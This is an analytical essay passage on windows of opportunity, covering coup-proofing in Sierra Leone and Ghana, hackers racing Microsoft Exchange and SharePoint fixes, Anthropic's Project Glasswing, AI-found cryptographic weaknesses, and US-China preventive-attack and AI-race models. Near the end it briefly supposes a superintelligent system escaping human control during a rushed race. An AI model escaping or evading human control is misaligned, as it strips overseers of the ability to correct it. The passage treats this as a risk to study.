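Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone built a second armed force while the army was weak. In March 1971 soldiers led by the army's commander, John Bangura, tried to overthrow him and failed. Stevens had Bangura executed and brought in troops from neighboring Guinea, who protected him until 1973. During that time he built the second force, a paramilitary police force called the Internal Security Unit, with Cuban help.

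The army did not stop him. His government executed several people in 1975 for an alleged plot, whose existence is disputed, and he stayed in power until he retired in 1985. De Bruin counts Sierra Leone as a success for counterbalancing, along with Cuba under Fidel Castro. She contrasts them with Ghana and with Mali, where officers overthrew President Modibo Keita in 1968 after he had built up a popular militia.

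Stevens had two advantages over Nkrumah. The failed coup had removed some of the officers most willing to act and warned the rest. The Guinean troops also protected him immediately, so he was in much less danger while he recruited and trained his own men. Training a new force usually takes years, though an armed force run by AI might be ready much sooner.

Other rulers have used the same opportunity. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, finds that dictators tend to increase counterbalancing after a failed coup, though the effect is moderate. His two examples are Sierra Leone and Turkey.

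### Does the new force cause the coup?

Rulers have the most reason to build a guard when they already expect a coup, so coup attempts would tend to follow the creation of new guards even if the guards provoked nobody. De Bruin acknowledges that her data cannot rule this out. Kyzym's result makes it harder to rule out, because a country that has just had a failed coup may be about to have another regardless of what its ruler builds.

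The increase in coup attempts in the year after a ruler creates a new force could also understate how many attempts the force provoked. Sudduth argues that rulers wait until the army is weak before creating one, and if so, that year should otherwise be unusually safe. Overstatement and understatement probably both occur, because some rulers build a guard in a panic and others wait for a good moment, but nobody knows which error is larger.

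De Bruin finds a clear increase in coup attempts only after rulers create militias and intelligence services, not after they create presidential guards. If the increase occurred only because rulers create new forces when they already fear a coup, attempts should be especially common after the creation of presidential guards, since a ruler who fears an imminent coup would presumably want armed men around his palace first. The finding therefore suggests that at least part of the effect comes from the army's reaction. The evidence is weak, though, because rulers may create militias in different kinds of crisis.

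A ruler's new forces may also do more harm if he already faces a high risk of a coup. Jonathan Powell (2017), who studied authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011, found that heavy protection against coups was associated with considerably more civil war when the risk of a coup was high, and with no change when it was low. He argues that threatened leaders hesitate to use their best-armed units against rebels because they need those units for their own protection.

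A better test would use forces created at times unrelated to the risk of a coup, perhaps because a foreign government decided when to fund them. Without such a test, the statistics support the idea that rival forces can provoke coups but don't show how often they do. Ghana adds direct evidence that officers can see a guard as a threat to their future, but the officers there might have launched a coup even without one.

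### Demanding something that lasts

Officers who are strong now but expect to be weak later could ask for a lasting guarantee instead of seizing power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, use this idea to explain why rich elites have sometimes given poor people the vote. In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only at certain times, such as during a recession. The elite can offer them money, but has little reason to continue once the crisis has passed. If the poor do not trust the elite to keep paying, it has to offer something more durable, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the vote serves this purpose.

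The figures from the first section show why money may not be enough to prevent a revolution. Suppose a revolution is worth four years of the prize to the poor, each year counts for nine-tenths as much as the year before, and the poor are strong this year but have only a 10 percent chance of being strong in any later year. If the elite gave them the whole prize in strong years only, the payments would be worth just 1.9 years of the prize. A permanent 40 percent share would be worth four years, enough to prevent the revolution. If the poor had a 50 percent chance of being strong in each later year, payments in strong years alone could be worth up to 5.5 years, and the elite could prevent a revolution without giving up any formal power. A group that is rarely strong therefore has more reason to insist on lasting institutions.

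The vote lasts longer than a payment because it gives the poor a say in later decisions. In *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* (2026), Acemoglu distinguishes de jure (formal) power from de facto power. People without the vote get de facto power from their ability to organize unrest or revolution. Extending the vote to them turns some of this temporary power into de jure power.

Democracy does not always last, because it redistributes income and so gives the elite a reason to take power back in a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson find that very unequal countries may swing back and forth between democracy and dictatorship.

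Rulers can also be afraid to make lasting concessions. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, points out that sharing power strengthens the opposition, which cannot promise never to use its new strength against the ruler. The ruler may therefore refuse to share power even when he knows that refusing will cause a revolt. Nkrumah could have reassured his officers by putting the guard back under the army's command, but then the guard could no longer have protected him from them.

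## Break-ins timed to beat a security fix

Wars and coups are rare, and the people who start them seldom explain their timing honestly. But computer network break-ins happen every day and often leave dated traces, so security firms can count them before and after a new defense arrives. The defense here is a security fix, a software update that removes a flaw. The holder is the network's owner, and the challengers are hackers who want access.

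A security fix blocks new break-ins through a flaw but does not remove intruders who have already used it. They often leave a backdoor, a hidden way back in that does not depend on the flaw. A hacker who breaks in the day before the fix may keep access for months, but the same attack would fail a day later. Hackers who expect a fix therefore have a reason to break into as many networks as possible first, including some that may never be useful.

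### When to spend a secret

A flaw unknown to the software's maker is valuable to hackers, but each use risks revealing it. Weaver (2021), in *The Microsoft Exchange Hack and the Great Email Robbery*, argues that while such a flaw is secret, attackers use it only on targets that justify the risk. Once they think a fix is coming, they have little secrecy left to protect, so they attack faster.

Suppose each break-in has a 1 percent chance that somebody notices it and gets the flaw fixed. If the hacker expects the flaw to yield another 500 units of value over the coming years, one more break-in carries an expected loss of 5 units, so a small business worth 1 unit is not worth attacking. If a fix is a week away, the flaw may have only 20 units left to yield. The expected loss is then 0.2 units, so the small business is worth attacking.

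This race can happen without a commitment problem, because the owner of a network usually doesn't know the hacker exists and so makes no offer. Spreading the arrival of the defense over several years, which kept the peace in the first section's example, would therefore only give hackers several more years to break in.

### Microsoft Exchange, 2021

Many organizations run their email on Microsoft's Exchange software, and anyone who breaks into an Exchange server can read every message it handles. In early 2021, hackers were using four Exchange flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Microsoft blamed a Chinese group it called Hafnium. The dates below come from Krebs on Security (2021), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs.

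| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 3 | Earliest known attacks |
| January 5 | DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security firm, warns Microsoft |
| February 18 | Microsoft tells DEVCORE it plans to release a fix on March 9 |
| February 26–27 | Attackers begin breaking into servers worldwide |
| March 2 | Microsoft releases the fix a week early |
| March 3 | Tens of thousands of servers are compromised, with thousands more every hour |
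| March 9 | About 100,000 of 400,000 servers still lack the fix |
| March 12 | About 82,000 still lack it |

The attackers had been fairly selective for almost two months. Then, about ten days before the planned release, they began installing backdoors on any server they could reach. Ryan Kalember of the security firm Proofpoint said it was almost as though they knew their window was about to close, according to The Japan Times (2021). From February 28, the security firm ESET saw five more espionage groups using the same flaws.

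Microsoft investigated whether someone had leaked its plans. It gives some security companies early notice of its fixes so that they can protect their customers, and 82 firms belonged to that program, though not all of them heard about every flaw. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Matthieu Faou of ESET pointed out that the groups active before March 2 could not have found the flaws by studying the fix. Several security firms had noticed the attacks in January, so even without a leak, Hafnium may have guessed that Microsoft knew too and that time was short. Weaver leaves both possibilities open.

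The fix then set off a second surge of break-ins. Anyone can study an update to learn what it repairs, so releasing one also reveals the flaw to attackers. ESET's *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* (2021) reports that many more groups were breaking into servers in bulk the next day. It identifies more than ten espionage groups and over 5,000 affected servers. Microsoft soon found criminals using the flaws to hold organizations' data for ransom.

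The window therefore closed for each server when its owner installed the fix. Three-quarters of the servers had it within a week, but only about 18,000 more got it in the next three days. If Microsoft had kept the flaws secret for longer, the slowest owners would have been safer from hackers who did not already know about them. But Hafnium was already compromising almost every server it could find when the fix came out, so Microsoft had little reason to wait.

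Hackers do not always behave this way. A Russian operation discovered three months earlier had put malicious software on the computers of up to 18,000 customers of SolarWinds, a Texas software company. Weaver notes that those hackers kept to traditional intelligence targets and never tried to exploit every victim. They may have wanted to avoid a strong American response, or may not have realized their access was about to end.

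### Counting the victims

Estimates of the number of Exchange victims vary widely. On March 5, Krebs reported that hackers had installed backdoors at 30,000 or more American organizations and at hundreds of thousands worldwide. A week later, a former US official put the worldwide total at 60,000 or more. According to FBI figures that The Record reported years later, Hafnium targeted over 60,000 American entities and succeeded against more than 12,700.

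Krebs explained that the early numbers came from large internet providers pooling the signs of compromise they could see. This method can count attempted break-ins as successful ones, which may be why the FBI's figure is so much lower. Even 12,700 organizations are far more than any intelligence agency could want to spy on individually. The hackers were collecting access they might want later.

The hackers also faced few consequences. China called Microsoft's accusation groundless. In July 2021 the United States and its partners attributed the campaign to China's Ministry of State Security, according to the Justice Department. Italian police later arrested an alleged member of the group, Xu Zewei, in Milan, and Italy extradited him to the United States. Weaver had warned in March 2021 that without consequences, hackers would have no reason to spare anyone when a secret flaw was about to lose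 its value, and one arrest several years later does little to change that.

### What the fix left behind

Most of the victims who found a backdoor on their servers removed it. By the end of March 2021, hundreds of American servers still had one, and their owners seemed unable to remove it. A federal court then allowed the FBI to delete the backdoors without first asking the owners. The Justice Department (2021) announced the operation in April and said the FBI was trying to notify everyone whose computers it had entered.

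The FBI removed the remaining backdoors of one early hacking group. It did not install Microsoft's fix or search for anything else that intruders had put on the victims' networks. A hacker who had used those weeks to move from the email server to other computers could still have been inside afterwards. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, warned that intruders could also remain after the fix was installed, since attackers had been at work for at least 58 days before it came out.

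So hackers kept access to many of the servers they had broken into before the fix, but only until somebody discovered the break-ins. An owner who suspects a break-in can erase and rebuild the server, which is much easier than retaking strongly defended territory.

### SharePoint, 2025

Four years later, hackers attacked SharePoint, the Microsoft software that many organizations use to store and share internal documents. SANS (2025), a cybersecurity training organization, dates the first known attempts to about July 7 and the first large wave to July 17. By July 21, Microsoft had released fixes for the versions it still supported. The Dutch firm Eye Security scanned more than 23,000 servers worldwide and found over 400 compromised systems (*From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation*, 2025). The victims reportedly included at least two US federal agencies, according to Krebs on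 Security (2025).

The count had been about 100 a few days earlier. Eye Security's chief hacker, Vaisha Bernard, thought 400 was still too low because many of the attacks left nothing to detect, according to Pakistan Today's *Cyber campaign hits 400 firms using Microsoft SharePoint* (2025).

The intruders wanted the servers' secret keys, which a server uses to recognize requests it should trust. A hacker with a copy of the keys can get back in even after the owner installs the fix. The attacker still has access "if you don't rotate those keys", an analyst said in CRN's *‘Patching Is Not Enough’ With Microsoft SharePoint Server Attacks*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advised owners to replace the keys, install the fix and then replace the keys again, according to The Stack. The second replacement shuts out anyone who stole the new keys before the fix was installed.

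The SharePoint break-ins are better evidence that hackers can keep their access after a fix than that they race to beat one. Microsoft had already tried to fix the flaw but had not fully succeeded, and someone publicly demonstrated an attack a few days before the first wave of break-ins. The hackers may have sped up because they had just learned of an opportunity, whether or not they expected it to end soon.

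### Project Glasswing

In both episodes, hackers were using the flaws before Microsoft could fix them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

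Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 large organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners were supposed to find and fix flaws in their software before hackers had an equally good model.

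Anthropic hoped this would help give defenders a "durable advantage", and later wrote of a permanent one. That depends on whether the supply of flaws can run out. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, described two possibilities in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The
newsletter column's writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. In the optimistic case, if models are only one step beyond human ability, the pool of flaws is huge but finite, and each repair leaves fewer for attackers. In the pessimistic case, every new model finds kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined. Defenders would then have an advantage only while their models were better than the attackers', and the race would start again with each release.

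Anthropic also warned about the transition, writing in April that defending the world's software might take years, while AI was likely to improve substantially within months. Stamos thought defenders had about six months before freely downloadable models caught up at finding flaws. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. By that estimate, the dangerous period would begin between December 2026 and June 2027.

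The company added about 150 organizations to the project that month, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. In October it opened a larger program with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

Early access also creates risks. Platformer quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now had powerful ways into almost every well-known piece of software. Hackers and foreign governments have more reason to steal such a model than an ordinary one, and a list of unrepaired flaws would be nearly as useful to them. The organizations left out also have to trust Anthropic's choice of whom to protect first. Starting with the largest software makers is sensible because Microsoft or Apple can protect millions of customers by repairing one product, but many customers are slow to install repairs, as happened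 with Exchange.

### More flaws found than fixed

Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic wrote that finding flaws was no longer the hard part. People still had to confirm each one, tell the software's maintainers, write a repair and get it onto users' machines. Some partners were also using the model to write repairs.

Anthropic therefore planned to shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and repairing them. It was also discussing with outside groups how to review and repair many more flaws in open-source software. Many open-source maintainers have no security team, so too many reports at once could easily overwhelm them.

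A defender's finding a flaw does not necessarily make it more dangerous, as long as the report stays secret. The danger grows if attackers find the flaw independently, which gets easier as their models improve. Publishing a fix also carries some risk, because it can start a smaller version of the race that followed March 2, 2021. Thousands of fixes could start thousands of these races, and AI can help hackers study each update faster. Automatic updates would help more than another model that finds flaws.

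A rise in the number of known flaws does not by itself show whether attackers or defenders are gaining, because attackers use only some of the flaws. Suppose attackers have been exploiting 1 percent of the 10,000 flaws recorded in a year, and AI then doubles the number recorded to 20,000.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1 percent while the number found doubles, attackers are exploiting 200 flaws instead of 100. If AI had only helped defenders find flaws that nobody else would have noticed, attackers would still be exploiting 100, and the share would fall to half a percent.

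Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, argues that attackers might keep pace with defenders because the best models are expensive to run for long periods. A defender has to check every part of a network, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising part. Defenders benefit from sharing the cost. When Microsoft pays to find and repair a flaw, every customer who installs the update gets the fix. Sharing helps much less with software that an organization has written or modified for itself.

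### A weakness in encryption

In December 2026 the race extended to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. On December 2, American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with its rival OpenAI, saying that while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

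The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of their discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The NSA, the intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks, said the American agencies had likewise found no "immediate and widespread threat". *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes a more alarming message from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. He told organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. Those two methods protect most web traffic, online banking and card payments.

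Post-quantum cryptography already provides a defense. Researchers designed it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break today's methods, and it uses different mathematics. The companies said that the new weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. This gives defenders an advantage they lacked with Exchange, because anyone can adopt the new standards without revealing what is wrong with the old ones. Still, every other laboratory learned from the announcement that there were weaknesses to find, and the companies acknowledged that American labs are not the only ones looking.

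Organizations are switching to post-quantum cryptography at very different speeds. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with their critical systems done sooner. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, supported a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up immediately, ahead of a January 1 deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The rest of the federal government has longer. An executive order signed in June requires its most important systems to change how they exchange encryption keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A slow agency could be exposed for eight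 years longer than Anthropic.

The NSA (2026) warned that the cryptography a device uses to check its own basic software can be difficult or impossible to replace after purchase. A government that buys equipment with vulnerable cryptography now may be stuck with that weakness until it replaces the hardware.

The new defense may not last either. A few days before the agencies' warning, Anthropic had published theoretical attacks on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. The company said the attacks had no practical consequences yet but lowered its long-term confidence in one form of that mathematics. The NSA left its standards unchanged, and Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses announced on December 5 were unrelated. The NSA also wants new systems to be able to change algorithms easily, which would matter a great deal if the algorithms had to be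 replaced again.

### Copying now to read later

Switching to post-quantum cryptography cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied, because the owner cannot re-encrypt a copy in someone else's archive. A spy agency can record encrypted traffic today, store it, and wait until it can break the old encryption. In June 2026 the White House said that foreign actors might already be doing this, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). By December the NSA was saying that foreign actors were in fact collecting encrypted data this way.

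The danger depends on how long the information has to stay secret. Suppose a hospital and an embassy each send a file in January 2027 with the old encryption, and a rival copies both but can't break the encryption until 2035. The hospital loses nothing if its file is a staff schedule that nobody will care about after a month. But if the embassy's file names an informant who needs protection until 2047, the file exposes the informant for twelve years. Switching to post-quantum cryptography in 2028 would not change either result. Organizations therefore have a reason to move their longest-lived secrets to the new encryption first, and the NSA has singled out such information as especially vulnerable.

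Anyone who collects encrypted data also has a reason to hurry now, because less traffic will use the old encryption as organizations switch. Hafnium had the same incentive in February 2021, but copying traffic is harder to notice than installing a backdoor on 12,700 organizations' servers. There are no public figures on whether collection increased after the December announcements, and there may never be any.

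The owner of copied data can sometimes make it worthless before anyone reads it, for example by changing a stolen password or ending a project whose plans have leaked. But the owner can't change a patient's medical history or the identity of someone who once passed on a secret.

### Access and political power

Hackers who break in before a security fix gain access to networks, which is not political power. The Exchange intruders took significant data from the Norwegian parliament but gained no authority over Norway. A government whose emails are stolen can still command its army, collect taxes and hold elections.

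Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed how hard it is to turn access into control. Withers recalls that many experts expected a sweeping cyberattack to be decisive, but cyberattacks played a fairly modest role. A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which makes it difficult to coordinate with an invasion. He thinks AI could remove that obstacle by carrying out whole operations without people.

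Access could also become more valuable in a crisis. American intelligence agencies believe Chinese state hackers have entered the networks of US infrastructure so they could disrupt it during a conflict. States might use similar access to sabotage each other's AI projects. Even then, the hackers would be supporting a government that already had an army and other means of force.

These attacks are also much easier to attempt than wars and coups, which limits the comparison. Hafnium's members could try thousands of networks remotely, and they lost almost nothing when an attempt failed. The officers who attacked Nkrumah's palace had one chance and could have been executed if they failed, so people in their position will often pass up a brief opportunity that a hacker would take.

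## The United States, China and a temporary lead in advanced AI

A government with much better AI than its rivals might gain power over them as well as access to their systems, whereas the hackers who broke into Exchange servers gained only access. Its AI could design weapons, plan cyberattacks or speed up the economy that pays for its armed forces, and for a while its rivals would have nothing comparable. Later they would have AI good enough to defend themselves, and the advantage would shrink or disappear.

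A temporary lead in advanced AI creates different temptations for the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, depending on which is ahead. The leader may want to use its lead before its rivals can build AI-based defenses, either by dictating terms to them or by wrecking their AI programs so that they never catch up. The follower may want to attack before the leader becomes too strong to attack. Each side's fear increases the other's, because a follower that expects the leader to use its advantage has more reason to strike first.

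### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined how continued rapid progress toward AGI would affect international stability, without trying to predict when AGI will arrive. They considered three scenarios in which the pressure to act might end in an attack. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

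Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the study's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025). The first is the shift in power that leaders expect, including its size and speed. The second and third are how well an attack would work and what it would cost. The fourth is whether leaders expect conflict with the rival anyway, or expect the rival to make excessive demands once it is stronger.

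The first section's bargaining model suggests why the leader may be more dangerous than the follower. Suppose again that permanent control of the prize is worth ten times as much as one year of control. The leader has a 90 percent chance of winning a fight today but only 50 percent next year, when its rivals will have better defenses. The follower has a 30 percent chance of stopping the leader today and none next year.

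A fight today is worth nine years of the prize to the leader, minus the damage from fighting. Its rivals can offer it at most this year's prize for waiting, so the leader attacks unless the damage would equal at least eight years of the prize. A fight is worth only three years of the prize to the follower, so damage equal to two years would deter it. The leader can accept much more damage because it is so likely to win. A nuclear war could easily do more damage than the whole prize is worth, in which case neither would attack.

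A state could attack an AI program without starting a nuclear war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. A state could also use hackers, saboteurs or assassins. Karl Mueller of RAND considers such attacks in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Many of these attacks could stay secret, which makes them hard to deter by threatening retaliation.

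Small attacks have smaller downsides for the attacker, but they also achieve less. If sabotage gives the follower only a 10 percent chance of stopping the leader, it is worth at most one year of the prize, so the follower in the example does better by waiting. Sabotage may also achieve only a delay, as the strikes on Iran did.

### Could a lead defeat nuclear retaliation?

Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a country seeking a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level. They add that this would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once, and they think it is not at all clear that AI will make it possible.

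James Fearon, whose bargaining model the first section used, is more skeptical. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI would have to give its owner either a first strike that reliably disarmed a nuclear rival or a nearly perfect defense against nuclear weapons, and he expects neither. Without one of these, other kinds of strength count for little against a nuclear-armed country. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A country that grew ten times richer with AI would still have to fear a rival's nuclear weapons.

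A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Suppose a rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all 200 is only 13 percent. If the chance for each weapon rises to 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82 percent, leaving an 18 percent chance that at least one survives to hit a city.

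The attacker also could not know which of these figures was right, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. Fearon stresses that being more intelligent does not supply the missing information. A rival can add decoys or decide where to send its launchers by flipping a coin, and no computer can predict a coin flip it cannot observe.

A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, since a rival could smuggle bombs into the leader's cities or release underwater drones near its ports. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defense already seem to have contributed to its development of a nuclear-powered torpedo. He grants that an AI able to control the minds of enemy leaders could defeat all these precautions, but nuclear weapons would then hardly be the main concern.

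His case is weaker for cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. He suggests isolating those systems from other networks and protecting radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026, which is a reason not to rely on encryption alone. Printed codes are safer because they don't depend on a mathematical problem that a more capable machine might solve.

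Fearon is probably right that a few months' lead would not let either country conquer the other. But nuclear deterrence protects only countries that have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally willing to take risks for them. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AI well on the battlefield might seize land from a non-nuclear opponent. AI-guided targeting could also help China disable American forces near Taiwan early in an attack. A temporary lead could therefore decide who holds disputed territory.

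Leaders can also start a war over an advantage that doesn't exist. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to neutralize their nuclear weapons, they would have the same reason to act whether or not Fearon was right. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and that mutual fear during a crisis is the greater danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise warns that unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to use force.

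### How long would a lead last?

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. American companies also had stronger unreleased models, so their lead was probably larger than outsiders could measure.

An article on Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues that such leads do not matter much. According to the article, new weapons have always spread to other countries with the means to build them, and AI should spread faster because digital technology is easy to copy. No country would then win the contest permanently, and being ahead would bring small and temporary rewards. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues instead that once AI does most AI research, the leading country's advantage can only grow, because the country with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest.

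Both could be partly right, because a lead that stays the same in months can still grow in capability. Suppose the follower always reaches the leader's current level six months later. If AI becomes twice as capable every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it becomes twice as capable every three months, the leader is 4 times as capable, and if it does so every month, 64 times. A six-month lead that hardly matters in one year could therefore be frightening a few years later.

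The leader would still have to turn better AI into better weapons. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a swarm of drones needs factories, supplies and trained units, and that people in large organizations disagree about thousands of small decisions. If a new weapon takes three years to build and deploy, rivals may get three years' warning, which they can use to develop a countermeasure that may be simpler than the weapon.

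Cyberattacks are the main exception because software needs no factory, so the leader could use a new hacking tool on the day its AI produced it. But the follower might steal the leader's models just as quickly, which would end the lead without a war. A lead is therefore most dangerous when the leader can use it at once and the follower cannot steal it.

### Would leaders recognize the window?

A closing window of opportunity affects only leaders who believe it exists. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a commission set up to advise Congress on China recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. But talk of winning can mean little more than support for American companies. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

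Michael Mazarr, another RAND researcher, doubts that either government sees a decisive moment coming. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mueller thinks China might be content to follow closely and copy American advances. If China expects to catch up, it has no reason to attack.

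These views could change quickly, and perhaps for bad reasons. Nobody can count AI the way spies count missiles, and tests of what a model can do are often inaccurate. Governments may also misread who controls AI. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers, who treated the success of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, as a sign of American state power, even though it was built by a private company, DeepMind.

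According to a RAND study quoted by Clark, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. Telling leaders about these possibilities could therefore make them more likely to attack, but keeping them ignorant would leave them unprepared if the possibilities came true.

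*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, RAND's summary of the study, notes that uncertainty might put especially strong pressure on leaders to act, but might also discourage them from taking great risks when nobody knows how large or close the danger is. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the uncertain years before AGI are the main problem. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because each side would know where it stood. This is plausible only if the race is open; a fast, secret race would combine the sudden shift in power that makes bargains fail with the uncertainty that worries Kreps.

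### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes to keep the peace by preventing anyone from becoming unassailable. Dan Hendrycks runs an AI safety organization, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded a company that prepares data for training AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

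Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start by covertly spoiling a training run, the process that produces a new model, and go as far as bombing data centers. If every government knows this, none should make such a bid. The proposal also includes keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and staying competitive with rivals.

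Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to make the follower's temptation to attack the leader's AI program a source of stability. The follower's ability to attack restrains the leader, so the follower doesn't have to carry out an attack. This works only if the leader's program stays vulnerable.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, reject the idea, and Mazarr has since summarized their objections. Neither country could destroy hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival noticed could prevent the attack. They fear that the two governments would watch each other with near paranoia, each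 ready to act on a misunderstanding.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in AI Frontiers, an online magazine, to the charge that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defense. They accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a serious provocation, but expect attitudes to change as its importance becomes clear.

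Their reply makes sabotage easier to justify, but it doesn't settle when a government should attack. If AI improves in many small steps, the leading country can take each one without doing anything that looks worth a war, much as the ruler in Svolik's model gradually takes power from his allies. A rival risks acting too late if it waits for proof of a bid for dominance, or attacking a project with no such aim if it acts on suspicion.

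The RAND researchers' objection about hundreds of targets is also weaker than it sounds, because a follower might not need to destroy a whole industry if corrupting one training run delayed the leader by several months. But the follower would then have to corrupt the next run too, while the leader was looking for the culprit.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

A country could instead try to reach AGI so far ahead of others that nobody can stop it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple game to explain why two countries might both try this and regret it. Each country chooses either its normal pace or a faster one with less attention to safety, without knowing what the other has chosen. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and AGI built at the faster pace is more dangerous for both.

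Suppose getting AGI first is worth 10 to a country and getting it second is worth 4. Two countries going at the same pace are equally likely to be first, but a country that speeds up alone has an 80 percent chance. The table shows the expected value for a country if a fast-built AGI does damage worth 2 to each of them, and if it does damage worth 4.

| What the two countries do | Damage worth 2 | Damage worth 4 |
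|---|---|---|
| Both go at the normal pace | 7 | 7 |
| It speeds up alone | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Only its rival speeds up | 3.6 | 2 |
| Both speed up | 5 | 3 |

If the damage is worth 2, each country does better by speeding up, no matter what the other does. Both therefore end up with 5, although both would have had 7 at the normal pace. If the damage is worth 4, each country prefers the normal pace unless it expects its rival to speed up.

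*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the greater the advantage superintelligence would bring, the more dangerous it is to race for it. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to whoever builds it first, and that governments understand this. If they are right, a government that is losing the race has a strong reason to go to war, and any system that escaped human control would be extremely powerful. Racing also makes loss of control more likely, because it leaves less time to develop ways of controlling the system.

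Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma and think governments can escape it by checking on each other. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, explains how this might work in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. The most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, so inspectors could keep track of where most of them are. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so a government could account for how it had used most of its computing power, and inspectors could concentrate on the rest.

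This would be much harder to verify than the number of missiles in silos. A country can rent chips abroad or hide who controls them, and a better training method lets it do more with the same chips. Governments are also reluctant to show a rival how their best systems work.

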